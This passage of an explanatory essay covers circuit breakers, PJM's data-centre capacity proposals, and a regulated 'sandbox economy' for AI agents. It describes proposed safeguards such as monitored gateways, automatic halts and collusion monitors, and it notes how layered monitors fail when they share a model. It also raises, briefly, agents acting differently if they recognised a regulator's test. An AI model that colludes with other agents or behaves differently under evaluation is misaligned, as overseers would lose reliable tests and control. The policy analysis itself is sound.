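American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close until the next day. The pause gives people time to find out why prices are falling and gives buyers time to arrive. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Prices began to recover immediately after a five-second pause in one futures market.

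The evidence on halts is mixed. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared halts in single shares with periods when prices had moved as much but trading continued. Volatility on the next full day was 50 to 115 percent higher after halts than after those periods. Officials may have called halts when they expected more news, so the halts may not have caused all of the difference.

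Traders can also anticipate a halt. In January 2016 China began pausing trading after a 5 percent fall and closing the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early on the rule's first day and again three days later, within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that such a rule can make a halt more likely, because investors sell as prices approach the threshold for fear of being unable to sell later.

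### PJM's plans for data centres

Data centres and households in PJM's region buy capacity in the same auction. In 2026 PJM proposed two ways to separate them, and both needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

One example is a single extra "backstop" auction to fill PJM's 6,831-megawatt shortfall. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes the original plan, under which the auction would accept only new resources that start operating by June 2032 and offer them terms of up to 15 years. Existing plants would therefore not receive the price needed to attract new ones, although they do in the ordinary auction. PJM would pay at most $555 per megawatt per day on average, so filling the whole shortfall would cost up to about $1.4 billion a year.

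FERC largely accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, reports that FERC had focused on who should pay. PJM filed an amended version a month later. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding would open on 1 March 2027 and PJM would publish the results on 10 May. PJM would divide the cost according to how much large loads are growing in each zone.

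By then there may be much less to buy. Utilities have lowered their forecasts of large new loads, and analysts at the bank Jefferies think the auction could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

Even dividing the cost correctly between zones would not guarantee that data centres pay it. PJM would bill electricity suppliers, many of which also serve households. If a supplier owed $50 million and spread it evenly over all the electricity it sold, a data centre that used a fifth of that electricity would pay $10 million and the other customers $40 million. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that PJM acknowledged the plan depends on states protecting retail customers from such cost shifts.

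PJM's other proposal was to cut off data centres first when electricity runs short. *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) would have applied this to new loads of at least 50 megawatts that did not bring enough new capacity of their own. In a shortage, the local transmission company would have had ten minutes to reduce these loads' use of the grid, though the loads could have switched to backup generators where the rules allowed it. PJM also planned to leave further large loads out of its forecasts for later auctions until enough new supply was on offer, which would have limited their effect on the price households pay.

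The separation was incomplete even as designed, because other customers would have paid the data centres for each cut. The justification was that the cuts protected those customers from blackouts.

FERC rejected the curtailment plan on 9 October, objecting that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such loads, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication. PJM has since proposed reviewing requests from large loads and power plants together, within a year (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could shorten the wait for new supply, but it does not stop data centres from raising other customers' prices in the meantime.

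### A sandbox economy for AI agents

Electricity regulators are trying to separate two groups that already share a market, but with AI agents it may still be possible to build the boundary before the market is shared. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable their boundary is. Permeability is how much events inside and outside the economy can affect each other, which is close to what economists would call coupling.

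A laboratory that gives agents play money and no internet access has designed an impermeable sandbox. If businesses instead adopt agents one by one and let them pay anybody, they create an emergent, fully permeable sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this is the same as agents taking part in the existing economy, and they think current trends lead towards something like it. They worry that a flash crash among agents could then cause widespread financial harm outside the sandbox.

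One of their suggestions is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. A crash in that currency would then affect people's savings less directly. They admit that the boundary has to let something through, since "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless." Agents need to be able to pay outside suppliers to buy goods for people.

They also acknowledge that insulation depends on the sandbox's share of all economic activity. Suppose a crash destroys half the value of a year's activity inside the sandbox, and a tenth of that loss reaches outsiders. Outsiders lose about 0.05 percent of their income if the sandbox accounts for 1 percent of the economy, and 3.3 percent if it accounts for 40 percent. The second loss is 66 times as large, even though the same fraction of the sandbox's loss reaches outsiders in both cases.

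No single actor controls permeability either. For example, 1,000 companies might have agents in a sandbox, and each could gain $1 million by letting its agents trade directly with the outside. Each company that does this adds $3 million to the expected cost of a crash, which all 1,000 share equally. It bears only $3,000 of the cost it adds, so it opens the connection. If they all do, each gains $1 million but bears $3 million in expected costs. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem and regard it as a major obstacle to designing an impermeable sandbox.

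A separate currency also doesn't prevent effects on other markets through shared inputs. Agents that trade only with one another still run in data centres, which need the same electricity and memory chips as other buyers.

### Safeguards inside the market

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a later paper by much the same group, proposes rules for such a market. Every connection to the outside would pass through a monitored gateway, and people would check important actions before they took effect. The paper also proposes automatic halts, which could range from slowing a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity. One possible trigger is a single group of agents taking over an unusual share of some resource, so the halts would respond to size as well as prices.

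Other proposals would change what agents gain from their actions. Agents would pay a tax on the costs they impose on others. Before high-stakes work, they would also put down a deposit and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and monitors would search the record of transactions for signs of collusion.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a central "leakage problem" in this design: the market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every channel through which it does so can also carry harm out of the market. They doubt that people could check everything, given how much agents would produce. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for certified agents.

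The rules rely on several layers whose failures are largely uncorrelated, because no single measure is expected to be enough. Four layers that each miss a tenth of dangerous events let only one event in 10,000 past them all if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same events. Layers that use copies of the same AI model as a monitor could easily be closer to the second case.

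### What a limit on size costs

Capping an agent's share of a market would reduce its effects elsewhere without anyone having to find every channel, but it would also reduce the good the agent does. The table shows a hypothetical AI purchasing service that saves its customers $10 million a year for each percent of the market it handles. Its effects on other people cost them $200,000 a year times the square of that percentage.

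| Market share | Customers' savings | Other people's losses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| 25% | $250 million | $125 million | $125 million |
| 40% | $400 million | $320 million | $80 million |

The best limit in this example is 25 percent. For a service that would otherwise have reached 40 percent, this limit costs its customers $150 million and saves everyone else $195 million. If the losses were instead a steady $5 million for each percent, every extra percent would do more good than harm, so any limit would reduce the total net benefit. A limit might still be fairer, since the people who bear the losses are not the ones who save money.

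A size limit therefore raises the total only if harm eventually grows faster than benefit. That seems likely where supply is close to capacity, as in PJM's recent auctions, and less likely where there is slack, as in the Kenyan villages. The best limit would change as the slack ran out, so a limit set in a year with plenty of slack could be far too high a few years later.

### Who counts as one actor

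The 25 percent limit fails if four services, each with a quarter of the market, use the same model and all increase their orders in the same week. The CFTC's rule for adding up positions might not apply to them, because independent companies can use the same model without any agreement or common owner.

PJM adds up the load at a single site within a one-mile radius, so a developer cannot avoid the 50-megawatt threshold for large loads by giving each building its own connection. The developer could still build nine 45-megawatt data centres a few miles apart. Together they would need 405 megawatts, but none would count as a large load.

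Tomašev and colleagues propose tying each agent to its legal owner. This would reveal when one company is behind 1,000 agents, but the register would also have to list each agent's model to reveal when 1,000 companies use the same one. Companies that share a model may still make quite different decisions if their instructions and data differ, so a rule that treated them all as one actor would go too far. The important factor is how correlated their decisions are. A regulator could estimate this by putting registered agents through the same simulated shortage and counting how many rush to buy at once, though agents might behave differently in the real market, particularly if they recognised the test.

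### When the rule is worth changing

An effective limit also gives the actor it restrains a reason to get rid of it. If the purchasing service keeps a tenth of what it saves its customers, raising the limit from 25 to 40 percent would earn it another $15 million a year. Lobbying for the higher limit would be steering, and the service had no such financial reason to do it when it was small.

Banks have done this on a large scale. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that also owned an investment bank. The law gave the new company, Citigroup, two years, with possible extensions, to sell the businesses that banks could not own. Congress changed the law in 1999, before that deadline. Banks had campaigned against the old rules for years and regulators had already loosened them, so the merger was probably not decisive, but it left a very large company counting on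 the change.

The CFTC adopted broader position limits in 2011, but two financial trade associations sued, and a federal judge struck the limits down the following year. The commission did not finish replacing them until 2020.

A large actor has some reason to influence policy even without a limit, if only to prevent one. If lawmakers made a limit harder to change, lobbying against it would be less worthwhile, but mistakes would also be harder to correct. China, for example, was able to drop its trading halt within a week because regulators were free to suspend it.
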